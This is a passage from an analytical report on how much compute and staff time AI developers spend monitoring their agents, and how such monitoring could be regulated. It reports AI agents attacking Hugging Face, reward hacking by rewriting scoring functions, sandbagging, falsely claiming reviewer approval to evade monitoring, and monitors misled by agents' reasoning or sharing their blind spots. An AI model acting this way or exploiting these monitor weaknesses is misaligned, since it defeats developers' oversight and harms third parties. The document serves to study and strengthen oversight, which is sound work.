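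The last two rows of the table describe plausible cases. Goodfire tested three open-source models on three common benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. Even a perfect first check for reward hacking would send every attempt that contained it to the next check, so tiering would save at most half the cost. A developer in that position would do better to count the minor cheating, fix the tasks that encourage it, and keep the expensive checks for rarer and more dangerous behaviour.

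Deep investigations can use most of the monitoring budget even when very few runs reach them. Suppose the second check sends one in 20 of the runs it reads for investigation, and investigating a run takes ten times as much compute as the run itself. Investigations then cover only 0.1% of all runs but add one percentage point of overhead, more than the two earlier checks combined.

No developer could investigate everything as thoroughly as METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, which took about $300 of API credits per transcript. Goodfire mentions a recent Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that involved 481 million transcripts. At METR's rate, investigating them would cost about $144 billion. Most were probably much shorter than the ones METR read, but even at a thousandth of the price the total would be about $144 million.

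People are even scarcer. In this example, a developer with a million runs a day would have 1,000 investigations a day. If one in ten led to an alert, and each alert took someone half an hour to judge, that would be 50 hours of skilled work every day. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts in corporate security centres already face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% experience burnout.

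### What the first check misses

A tiered system detects misconduct only if every tier passes it on. If the probes flag 80% of misconduct and the reviewer recognises 90% of the misconduct it reads, the system detects 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Even a flawless reviewer would raise this only to 80%. With four tiers that each pass on 90% of the misconduct they receive, the system detects about 66%.

For this reason, GovAI asks companies to report how many simulated attacks reach human review, and how many of those the reviewers escalate. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag such attacks, but later filters can discard flagged transcripts, so fewer may reach human review. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence of the monitor's reliability if employees notice only obvious cases.

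The loss may be small when the probes are good. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* summarises results from Hoagy Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), who found that a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's performance at misuse detection and cost little more than the probe alone. Probes also sometimes outperform the more expensive tier. Goodfire, which sells monitoring tools, reports that its probes caught reward hacking that language models reading the agents' reasoning had missed. If such a model could dismiss the probe's flags, adding it as a second tier would make detection worse. It would be safer to pass cases with very high probe scores to the next tier whatever the language model concludes.

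OpenAI's random 5% sample partly makes up for the first tier's misses, though it catches few individual acts. In the example, it would raise detection from 72% to 72.9%, because the reviewer would see 5% of the misconduct that the probes missed. It would also more than double the overhead, from 0.9% to about 1.9%, because 5% of the unflagged work is more than twice the amount of flagged work. If catching more misconduct were the only aim, the developer should instead lower the probes' threshold to flag the next most suspicious 5% of runs. That would add about the same overhead and should probably catch more.

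The random sample is worth having because it lets the developer estimate how many cases the probes miss. Suppose 1,000 of ten million runs contain misconduct. The probes flag 800 of the 1,000, and the reviewer confirms 720. From the 720 confirmed cases alone, the developer can't tell whether the probes missed two cases or 20,000. The reviewer then reads a random 5% of the unflagged runs, or 490,000, and finds nine more cases. It probably overlooked a tenth, and ten cases in 5% of the unflagged runs imply that the probes missed about 200 in all.

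Because the estimate is based on nine cases, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 90 to 380. The estimate also leaves out misconduct that the reviewer can't recognise. Still, the developer would learn from it that its probes catch most misconduct rather than a small fraction, and the nine transcripts are the examples it needs to train better probes.

### Reading runs at random

How much work must a developer read to find a rare fault? Suppose one run in 10,000 shows the fault, and the monitor catches it in 80% of the faulty runs that it reads. Each run read then has a 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.00008 chance of revealing the fault. The chance of finding nothing in n runs is (1 − 0.00008)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

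n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00008) ≈ 37,400

So the developer has to read about 37,400 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

This number hardly depends on the total number of runs, so random reading takes a much smaller share of compute for a large developer than for a small one. If a developer's agents do a million runs a month, 37,400 is 3.7% of them, and if checking a run takes 20% as much compute as the run itself, the checks add 0.75 percentage points of overhead. With 100 million runs, they add less than 0.01 points.

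Reading a random sample suits faults that every copy of a model shares, since the developer needs to find only one case. Network engineers rely on the same principle. As traffic grew, they recorded perhaps one packet in every 1,000, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. An attack that floods a network sends so many packets that plenty still end up in the sample.

A single disastrous act appears in only one run. If monitors read 5% of runs and catch 80% of the misconduct in them, they have a 4% chance of noticing that act, and may do so only after the damage is done. Harm also builds up while the developer waits for a repeated fault to appear in the sample. With 5% sampling, agents complete about 750,000 runs, about 75 of them faulty, before monitors have read 37,400.

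The developer can read far fewer runs if it knows which kind of task produces the faulty ones. Suppose all the faulty runs involve one kind of task, which makes up 1% of the work. One run in 100 of that kind is then faulty, and reading 373 of them gives the same 95% chance. If the developer guesses the wrong kind, it will find nothing in those 373 runs. It therefore makes sense to sample suspicious kinds of work heavily and every other kind at least lightly.

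A developer that reads 37,400 runs and finds no sign of a fault has good evidence that the fault affects fewer than one run in 10,000, as long as the monitor catches 80% of cases. If the monitor catches only 8%, the developer needs to read about 374,000 runs to have the same confidence.

### The inspection game

Random checks have another advantage when a wrongdoer can choose when to act. If an inspector checks every tenth run, anyone who works out the schedule can safely break the rules in the other nine. This is why the inspector randomises in what game theorists call the inspection game.

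Suppose that a violator gains g if nobody inspects and loses f if somebody does, and that an inspection always reveals the violation. If the chance of inspection is p, the violator can expect

(1 − p) × g − p × f

This is zero, which leaves the violator indifferent between breaking and keeping the rule, when

p = g / (g + f)

Any higher chance of inspection makes violation a losing bet. If the loss is nine times the gain, the inspector needs to check just over 10% of the time. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain, it takes just over 80%. (In Becker's model the offender keeps the gain even when caught, so the formula there is slightly different.)

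A single inspection rate for all work would be wasteful. If half of a company's work needs a 10% inspection rate to deter violations and the other half needs 80%, the company can deter violations everywhere by checking 45% of the work overall. Checking 45% of each half would take the same effort but would not deter violations in the half that needs 80%. To deter violations everywhere with one rate, the company would have to check 80% of all work.

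Inspectors have incentives too. If the threat works and nobody breaks the rules, inspections find nothing, and there seems little reason to keep paying for them. Suppose each inspection costs $1 and prevents $1,000 of harm when it finds a violation. An inspector who decides case by case will look only if at least one run in 1,000 contains a violation. Below that rate violators face no inspections, so violations rise to roughly that level and settle there.

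In this version of the game, raising the penalty reduces inspections but not violations, because the inspector cuts back until violators are again indifferent between violating and complying. The inspector can avoid this by committing to an inspection rate in advance and keeping to it even when inspections find nothing. An AI developer can do this more easily than a police force can, by writing the sampling rate into its software and making it hard for a busy team to lower.

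All of this assumes a violator that weighs the chance of being caught against the penalty. Anchor, the agent that committed most of the crimes in the simulated town, showed little sign of doing so. With an agent like that, a 10% chance of inspection leaves nine violations in ten unnoticed, however large the penalty. The formula is a better guide to inspecting companies, which have money to lose.

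### Matching monitoring to risk

For agents that can't be deterred, the budget should go where it prevents the most harm. In this invented example, a company divides its compute equally between agents that make payments and agents that summarise meetings. Without monitoring, the payment agents would do harm worth ten times their compute, and the meeting agents would do harm worth a tenth of theirs. Monitoring has the exponential returns described earlier, with k = 10.

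| Where the monitoring goes | Overhead on payments | Overhead on meetings | Average overhead | Remaining harm, as a share of all agent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 23% | 23% | 23% | 51% |
| Only to payments | 46% | 0% | 23% | 10% |
| Evenly, with a larger budget | 39% | 39% | 39% | 10% |

Moving the whole monitoring budget to the payment agents cuts the remaining harm by four-fifths. The company would need 70% more monitoring to get the same result by spreading it evenly. In practice, it should still run a light check on the meeting agents, in case it has misjudged them.

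Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives a more formal rule for placing review where it improves results most. Let s be the fraction of an agent's outputs on some kind of task that are correct before anybody corrects them. The amount of that work to put under review is proportional to

s × √(s × (1 − s))

The formula's allocation is largest for tasks where the agent's success rate, s, is 0.75. If the agent is nearly always right, reviewers rarely find anything to fix, and if it is mostly wrong, so much needs redoing that review is a poor use of effort. A kind of task with s = 0.5 gets 77% of the peak allocation, and one with s = 0.99 gets 30%. Strictly speaking, the formula allocates delegated work rather than reviewers' hours. The position of the peak also depends on Azevedo's assumptions, including that the burden of oversight rises with the square of its amount. The support for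 the framework comes from simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, so the general shape deserves more trust than the figure of 0.75.

The rule is about ordinary quality, so applying it unchanged to misconduct would be a mistake. An agent that behaves properly in 99.99% of its runs would get about 3% of the peak allocation, even if the one bad run in 10,000 could empty a bank account. A developer has to weight each kind of work by the harm it could cause.

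Good placement also can't rescue a budget that is far too small. In one of Azevedo's examples, an agent gets 55% of its outputs right, reviewers catch 65% of the errors in what they read, and the company wants 80% of the final outputs to be right. The fraction it must review is

(0.80 − 0.55) / ((1 − 0.55) × 0.65) ≈ 85%

If reviewers can read only half of the outputs, no method of random selection will reach the target. Improving the agent would help more. If it got 70% right by itself, reviewing 51% would be enough.

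Companies can also misplace monitoring by judging agents on work that reviewers have already corrected. In another of Azevedo's examples, an agent is right two-thirds of the time, but once reviewers have corrected 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work is right. A manager who saw only the finished work might decide the agent no longer needed much review. Azevedo calls this masking, and recommends basing an agent's freedom on its results before correction. For misconduct, the equivalent is what the agent attempted, including anything a sandbox or monitor stopped.

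The rate of misconduct is not enough to decide where monitoring should go, as OpenAI's treatment of Astra shows. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI still added misalignment monitoring to all of Astra's tool use for customers, "with significant compute cost". Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, so one bad run could do more damage. It is also less likely to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, so it may have received fewer flags partly because the monitors missed more.

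## Who watches the monitors, and what does that add?

A monitor can miss misconduct, flag harmless work or share the faults of the agent it examines, so somebody has to check the monitors too. Those checkers can also be wrong, which seems to call for an endless chain of checks. The added layers need little compute if each uses a fifth as much as the layer below, since even an endless chain would raise a 20% overhead to only 25%. Human attention is harder to supply, because people have to judge the alerts that reach the end of the chain.

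### What extra layers cost

Suppose monitors use 20% as much compute as the agents, the monitors' own monitors use 20% as much as that, and the pattern continues forever. The total overhead is

20% + 4% + 0.8% + 0.16% + … = 25%

If each layer uses a fraction r of the compute used by the layer below, the total overhead is r / (1 − r), and monitoring's share of all compute is exactly r. With r at 20%, the whole chain takes 20% of all compute, compared with 16.7% for a single layer. As in a hierarchy of managers, most of the compute is used at the bottom. The total stays small only if the layers shrink quickly. The overhead is 100% when r is 50%, and it grows without limit if every layer uses as much compute as the last.

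Each added layer of monitoring uses as much compute as the first if it rereads every transcript in full. A second monitor could use a fifth as much by rereading a random fifth of the transcripts. Reading only the first monitor's verdicts would use even less, but a verdict of "harmless" contains no information about what that monitor overlooked.

Errors may not shrink from layer to layer as costs do, because monitors can share blind spots. A developer worried about its monitors therefore needs a different kind of check more than another copy of the same one.

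### Can a chain of guards work?

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) traces the problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who joked that it was pointless to put a wife under guard because the guards couldn't be trusted either. Plato was more optimistic and thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need oversight.

One of Hurwicz's answers was to have people monitor each other in a circle. Person B monitors A, C monitors how well B does it, and A monitors C, so three people are enough for everyone to be watched. His other answer relied on people's character. According to MPR News' *Leonid Hurwicz explained* (2007), his son described the theory as including "interveners", people who act altruistically instead of in their own interest.

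Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that a circle of monitors invites collusion because each monitor has some indirect control over the person monitoring them. A straight chain also allows collusion, since each monitor in Strulovici's model decides whether to investigate the previous one and can take a bribe to hide what they find. If nobody in this model has ethical motives and investigations sometimes fail, honest monitoring is impossible unless rewards and punishments can grow without limit.

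Rewards and fines have to grow from one monitor to the next. Suppose the next monitor is certain to investigate, and an honest investigation exposes a false accusation 80% of the time. If a monitor gets $100 for an accusation, the fine for inventing one must be at least $125, or inventing accusations is profitable. But a monitor facing a $125 fine would pay up to $125 for the next monitor's silence, so the next monitor's reward for exposing the false accusation must be at least $125. The fine for that monitor must then be at least $156. After ten steps, the reward is more than nine times the original $100.

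This result is about people and companies that respond to money. A developer can train an AI monitor to report misconduct without paying it. The worry then is whether the training worked, which the developer can test.

### Violations planted on purpose

Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills, because she is too busy to do it herself. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, final version published in 2012) considers how Ann should pay Bob. If she pays him a bonus whenever he reports a mismatch, or whenever he reports none, he can make that report without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

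In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will get him paid. Ann already knows the right answer, so she doesn't need a third person to check Bob, and the regress ends with her.

The payments have to reflect how often the owner plants a test. In Rahman's main example, checking takes the monitor effort worth 1. If the owner plants a violation with probability q, the monitor gets 1/(1 − q) for correctly reporting that all is well and 1/q for correctly reporting the violation. A monitor who checks earns 2 on average. One who always reports that all is well earns 1 and saves 1 in effort, so the monitor gains nothing by guessing. But if only 1% of cases are planted, the payment for catching one is 100, and it rises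 as tests get rarer.

Rahman finds similar tests in many workplaces. Airport security staff see images of bombs superimposed on their X-ray screens, and police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see if they hand them in. The tests fail if the person being watched tells the monitor which cases are planted. They also do a little damage when they require real work to go wrong, but Rahman suggests planting something harmless instead, such as asking a worker to change the colour of his socks.

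OpenAI and Anthropic use the same idea when they test monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain misconduct. If a monitor catches 360 of 400 planted attacks, its detection rate is 90%, give or take three percentage points. That margin of error doesn't depend on how much real work the monitor reads. For a developer whose agents complete a million runs a day, 400 tests a month is about one test for every 75,000 runs. Planted tests can therefore check the whole first layer while adding much less than the 4% that a second layer of monitors would.

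The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted attacks resemble real ones, so GovAI asks companies to make them similar. But a developer has few real attacks to copy, and can't plant a kind of misconduct it hasn't thought of.

Planted cases can also train a monitor, but Bob's problem returns if the training rewards the wrong thing. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training AI auditors that question another model to find out whether it has a hidden bad behaviour. An auditor rewarded for how concerning its findings looked learned to manufacture alarming ones. Rewarding it for identifying planted behaviours led it to describe conclusions it had not established.

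Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and by making half of the training cases innocent. Their auditor, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and almost never accused an innocent model. The innocent training cases were necessary to keep false accusations low.

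### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Incentives matter more when the auditor is a separate business. In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published an experiment on this from Gujarat, the Indian state where they had also studied pollution inspections. Factories there had to hire private firms to audit their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor that reported high pollution risked losing a customer. Auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher.

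The experiment changed how auditing worked for a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the rules. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because a bad reading had become harder to avoid.

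The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It suggests that repeating a sample of measurements is worth paying for, and that some improvements require hardly any extra labour. For example, someone other than the party being audited can choose the auditor without anybody doing more audits. The equivalent in an AI company would be to stop a research team from choosing the monitor for its own runs or setting that monitor's alert threshold.

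### How well AI audits AI

Testing how reliable AI auditors are requires transcripts for which the right answer is already known. Hall and Thompson used a collection from METR in which people had labelled misbehaviour by AI agents. They gave the transcripts to five models, from the small GPT-5 nano to GPT-6 Astra, and compared the models' verdicts with the human labels.

At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In one case of reward hacking that every model caught, an agent had rewritten the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass. The sandbagging result may not carry over to real use, because researchers typically produced those examples by instructing a model to sabotage a task and then deleting the instruction from the record.

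Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but that the models they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case. The difference comes from false alarms, which a developer can subtract from a total but not from an individual alert. Suppose an auditor is known to catch 80% of misconduct and to flag 5% of harmless runs. If it flags 6.5% of all runs, the true rate of misconduct is

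(6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%

The developer learns the rate without knowing which of the flagged runs are bad. This method works poorly for very rare misconduct. If ten runs in a million were bad, the auditor would flag 5.00075% of all runs, and a tiny error in the estimate of its false alarm rate would hide the difference.

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have prevented the refusals, but they kept the original ones so that they could compare their results with METR's. A developer that upgrades its monitor to a newer model should check for refusals, because an unreviewed transcript could otherwise be mistaken for a harmless one.

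METR had harder problems when it used AI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Its analysis agents, which often managed teams of other agents, wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. METR found them hard to understand and says they often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to rely on the agents for much of the rest. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, although people could not have read so much in the time available.

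The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, retells an example in which a second layer of checking made the result worse. One analysis agent did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the attacking agents' own message board.

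Anthropic had a simpler problem when it looked for cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems. The AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts missed some of them. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, and found a fourth incident in the missing transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that a basic scan had selected for signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

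### Monitors built from the model they watch

METR's analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models under investigation. METR estimates that about 5% of the agents in the attack were Sol and the rest were an internal research model. It noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed any.

If the monitor is the same model as the agent, it is equally capable, and the developer already has it running. But if an agent wrongly believes that an action is permitted, a copy of that agent may well believe it too. Hall and Thompson have also begun to study whether a model would be biased towards other models from the same company.

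An agent's beliefs can affect a monitor even when the two are different models. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site while writing repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later gave the record to a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

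But hiding the reasoning can also make misconduct harder to detect. In another of the incidents, the same monitor would probably have missed the misconduct if the agent had not written about the harm it was causing. OpenAI's tests also found that monitors usually do better with the reasoning than without it. A developer could review each transcript both ways and investigate if either review raises an alarm. That could nearly double the compute for this part of the monitoring, so a developer might do it only for its riskiest work. It would also produce more false alarms.

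A model from another company is less likely to share the agent's mistakes, but the developer would have to let that model read its internal work. The developer could avoid this by using one of its own older models, which would be somewhat less capable. Neither choice guarantees independence, since different companies' models learn from much of the same text. The developer can use planted attacks to check whether two monitors make the same mistakes. If each misses 20% of the attacks and their errors are unrelated, about 4% should get past both. If 15% get past both, the second monitor adds little.

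### People as the last layer

Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a day and ten of them contain serious misconduct. The monitor detects 90% of misconduct and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It raises nine real alerts and

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

false ones. Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, even though the monitor is right about 99.9% of all runs.

If each alert takes a person half an hour to judge, the day's alerts take about 505 hours, or 63 people working eight hours each. The next table varies only the false alarm rate. Its last column assumes a reviewer costs $100 an hour and each run uses $1 of compute.

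| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | Real alerts | Reviewers needed | Cost of review, relative to agents' compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 5,600 | 3,126 | 250% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 626 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 112 | 63 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 12 | 7 | 0.5% |

At the 5% false alarm rate in Hall and Thompson's test, human review would cost far more than all the compute, so no developer could send every alert from such a monitor to a person. Even at 0.1%, human review adds as much to the overhead as the endless chain of AI monitors did, and it would add ten times as much if a run used only ten cents of compute.

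When there are too few reviewers, making a monitor less sensitive can help them find more misconduct. Suppose the staff can judge 200 alerts a day. If they choose at random from the 1,009 alerts in the example, they will see about 1.8 of the nine real ones. If the developer makes the monitor less sensitive, so that it detects 80% of misconduct with a false alarm rate of 0.02%, it will raise only 208 alerts, and the staff will see about 7.7 of the eight real ones. Ranking the alerts by how suspicious they are would also help, and a developer should do both.

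Some misconduct is far more common than ten runs in a million. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and around 2% a severe case of evading monitoring, for instance by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved the work. For each behaviour, that rate would mean about 20,000 cases in a million runs. The monitor in the example would catch about 18,000 of them and raise fewer than 1,000 false alerts. Almost every alert would be worth reading, but there would be too many to read, so people would do better to study a few hundred and fix the cause, as with common reward hacking.

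Reviewers also make mistakes, as OpenAI's staff did in June when they let the ExploitGym evaluation continue. GovAI found only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published anything about this kind of monitoring, and neither reports how often reviewers treat a planted attack as serious. If reviewers dismissed half of the real cases, the published figures would look the same. GovAI also wants companies to report how long detection takes.

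Planted attacks can test reviewers and give them practice. A person who has rejected 111 false alerts for each real one may stop expecting to find anything. If the developer in the example planted 50 attacks a day, about 45 would reach the staff, and roughly one alert in 20 would deserve a serious response, instead of one in 112. Judging the extra alerts would take about 22 hours of staff time a day. Before shutting down any real work, staff would need a quick way to find out whether an attack was planted.

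The amount of AI work per person is also growing. According to OpenAI, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. Before June, the ratio was below one. The figure covers researchers' use of coding agents, so it probably leaves out most of the agents that OpenAI runs in training and tests, such as the tens of thousands in ExploitGym.

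Suppose a person can review an agent's work ten times as fast as the agent does it. At today's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, reviewing everything would take 31% of everyone's time. At a ratio of ten, it would take all of their time. If people spent 5% of their time on review, they could cover 16% of the agents' work today, but only 1.6% if the ratio rose to 31. As the number of agents grows, human coverage falls in proportion unless people review faster or more people are hired.

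For now, people see much of this work without being asked to monitor it. OpenAI reports that over the previous six months, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Each time, someone looked at what the agent was doing and might have noticed misconduct. This unplanned supervision will disappear as agents need less help, and developers that want to keep the same level of supervision will have to pay for dedicated monitoring.

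## Who should decide the share, and can a minimum be required?

Developers currently decide for themselves how much to spend on monitoring, and they have reasons to spend less than would be best for everyone. A government could require a minimum. Requiring monitors to catch a certain fraction of misconduct would probably work better than requiring them to use a certain amount of compute. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's frontier AI law sets either requirement.

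### Why a developer may monitor too little

A developer pays the full cost of monitoring but bears only part of the harm that monitoring would prevent. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. The users whose data was exposed had no say in how closely Meta monitored the agent.

The simple model of the best overhead gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose k is 10 and the expected harm without monitoring is ten times the cost of the agents' compute. The best overhead for society is 46%. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm acts as if the stakes were a tenth as large, so it stops at 23%. That is half as much monitoring, but it lets through ten times as much harm:

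| Fraction of harm the developer bears | Overhead it chooses | Remaining harm, relative to compute cost | Monitoring plus remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46% | 10% | 56% |
| Half | 39% | 20% | 59% |
| A quarter | 32% | 40% | 72% |
| A tenth | 23% | 100% | 123% |
| A hundredth | 0% | 1,000% | 1,000% |

If the developer bears a fraction a of the harm, it chooses a monitoring overhead that is ln(1/a)/k below the best one. This gap does not depend on the size of the stakes, as long as the developer monitors at all.

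Competition makes the gap wider. If a developer pauses a training run to investigate an alert, a rival may release a better model first. Customers who switch are a loss to the developer but not to society, because the rival serves them instead. If every dollar of monitoring also costs the developer a dollar of business this way, the developer that bears a tenth of the harm would choose an overhead of 16% instead of 23%.

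A rule that applied to every developer would remove most of this cost, which may be one reason people in the industry have asked for government help. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides), more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

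### Pressures that return some of the harm

The figure of one tenth is only an assumption, and the true fraction could be much larger. Customers who let agents into their own accounts want somebody to watch those agents, and may leave after a disaster. Insurers can charge less to a developer that monitors well. Courts can award damages, and bad publicity can make it harder to sell products and hire people. OpenAI accepted an overhead of roughly 20% after the attack on Hugging Face, although no law set that amount.

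These pressures don't have to be perfect. In the table, a developer that bears half the harm leaves society only slightly worse off than one that bears all of it.

Contracts, insurance and liability are weakest for the worst outcomes, however. Hugging Face had not hired the agents that attacked it, so it could not have demanded better monitoring in a contract. Insurance policies limit how much they pay out. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so one worth $2 billion bears at most a tenth of a $20 billion disaster, however strict the court is.

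### Liability, spending rules and result rules

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm but lets it set its own monitoring budget, and it knows far more about its agents than a regulator does. That is a big advantage when victims can trace the harm and the developer can afford to pay for it. Some US lawmakers want to strengthen this remedy. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted AI firms to have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others.

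A spending minimum is easy to state and applies before anybody gets hurt, so it doesn't depend on tracing harm or on the developer's wealth. But a developer could meet it by running the same weak monitor five times. The right number can also change quickly, as it did when Anthropic cut its misuse filter's overhead to about 1%. A law fixing the overhead at 20% would have made that improvement worthless to the company.

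The third remedy is to require a detection result, for example that monitors detect at least 80% of misconduct. Suppose there are two developers whose agents would each do harm equal to the cost of their compute, but one has good monitors (k = 20) and the other has weaker ones (k = 5).

| Rule | Good monitors | Weaker monitors | Average overhead | Average remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead of 20% | Prevent 98% of harm | Prevent 63% of harm | 20% | 19% |
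| Detection of 80% | Need 8% overhead | Need 32% overhead | 20% | 20% |

The two rules come out almost equal here, but the result rule is better once the second developer tries to improve. If that developer makes its monitors as good as the first developer's, its overhead falls from 32% to 8% under the result rule but does not fall under the spending rule. The result rule therefore gives it a reason to do the research.

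A rule that requires a minimum detection rate also has to limit false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. The rule should probably also set a deadline for a human response.

The choice of test matters as much as the number. Inspectors could plant attacks and measure how many a monitor catches, but testing the monitor in a laboratory would not show whether the developer uses it. Before July, attacks planted at random among all of OpenAI's agents would have exposed the work the company wasn't monitoring. Inspectors would have to keep writing new attacks, because a developer could train its monitor to recognise old ones.

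### Two earlier targets

People sometimes cite two older numbers as if they were precedents for a monitoring share. One is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Because the pledge excluded compute secured later, it would amount to only 2% of the new total if the company's compute grew tenfold.

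In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team that was to lead this work, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never given the team the promised amount and had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute. No outsider could check whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge, and the company faced no consequences when it didn't.

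In May 2024, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The recommendation had no means of enforcement, and neither California's law nor the EU AI Act adopted it.

Both targets were for research rather than monitoring. Some of that research was on how to supervise AI, but a company could have met either target without reading any transcripts of its own agents' work. It is a coincidence that OpenAI's pledge and its monitoring overhead are both 20%. The history still matters for designing a spending rule, because a percentage means little unless the rule defines what counts, specifies the total it is a percentage of, and lets someone outside the company check.

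### Audited disclosure of compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to do that checking. The method is meant to verify that companies are slowing down research that makes AI more capable, but the records it uses could also help outsiders measure how much monitoring companies do.

Each company would log all its compute in GPU-hours, with details such as the chip type and who ran the work. Monitoring would be one of four categories of work, alongside research and development, inference for customers and inference for the company's own use. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the work into these categories. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

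Every monitoring entry in the log would include a pointer to the work being monitored. An auditor could follow these pointers to calculate the monitoring overhead for each kind of work, and could check coverage by looking for agents that no monitoring entry points to.

A published breakdown of a company's compute may not show the public how much goes to monitoring the company's own agents. In an invented example, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, serving customers takes 21%, "safeguard classifiers" take 4%, and the rest is idle or used for other research. The classifiers use about 19% as much compute as serving customers does, but they look for misuse. The breakdown has no category for monitors of the company's own agents, so a government that wanted to regulate the monitoring share would have to add one.

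Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand a company that wants to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means six percentage points, the error would be tolerable for a category that takes up 64% of compute, but it could completely hide the 4% for safeguards. If it means 6% of each category, the true figure for safeguards would be between about 3.8% and 4.2%, which is accurate enough to enforce a minimum.

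A minimum would also give companies a reason to count ordinary quality checks as monitoring, whereas an order to slow down would give them a reason to disguise capabilities research as other work. Dean and Larsen warn that some misclassification can happen without explicit deception. They propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. A regulator could ask for a similar sample of monitoring work. Dean and Larsen recommend starting with the safety frameworks that California already requires, then moving to a channel with real liability for false statements, such as companies' financial disclosures.

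A legally required minimum share of compute makes more sense for inference than for monitoring. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use their compute for inference, with a minimum amount for outside customers. That rule could work even if the customers asked for nothing useful, because chips serving them can't train a stronger model. Compute spent on monitoring, by contrast, is wasted unless the monitor catches or deters something.

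### What banks' monitoring rules achieved

Banks have had to look for money laundering for decades, so they are a test case for what happens when the law makes private companies pay for monitoring. The US Bank Secrecy Act and similar laws elsewhere require banks to run a monitoring programme and report suspicious activity. These laws don't set a minimum budget, but the threat of very large fines has led banks to spend a lot.

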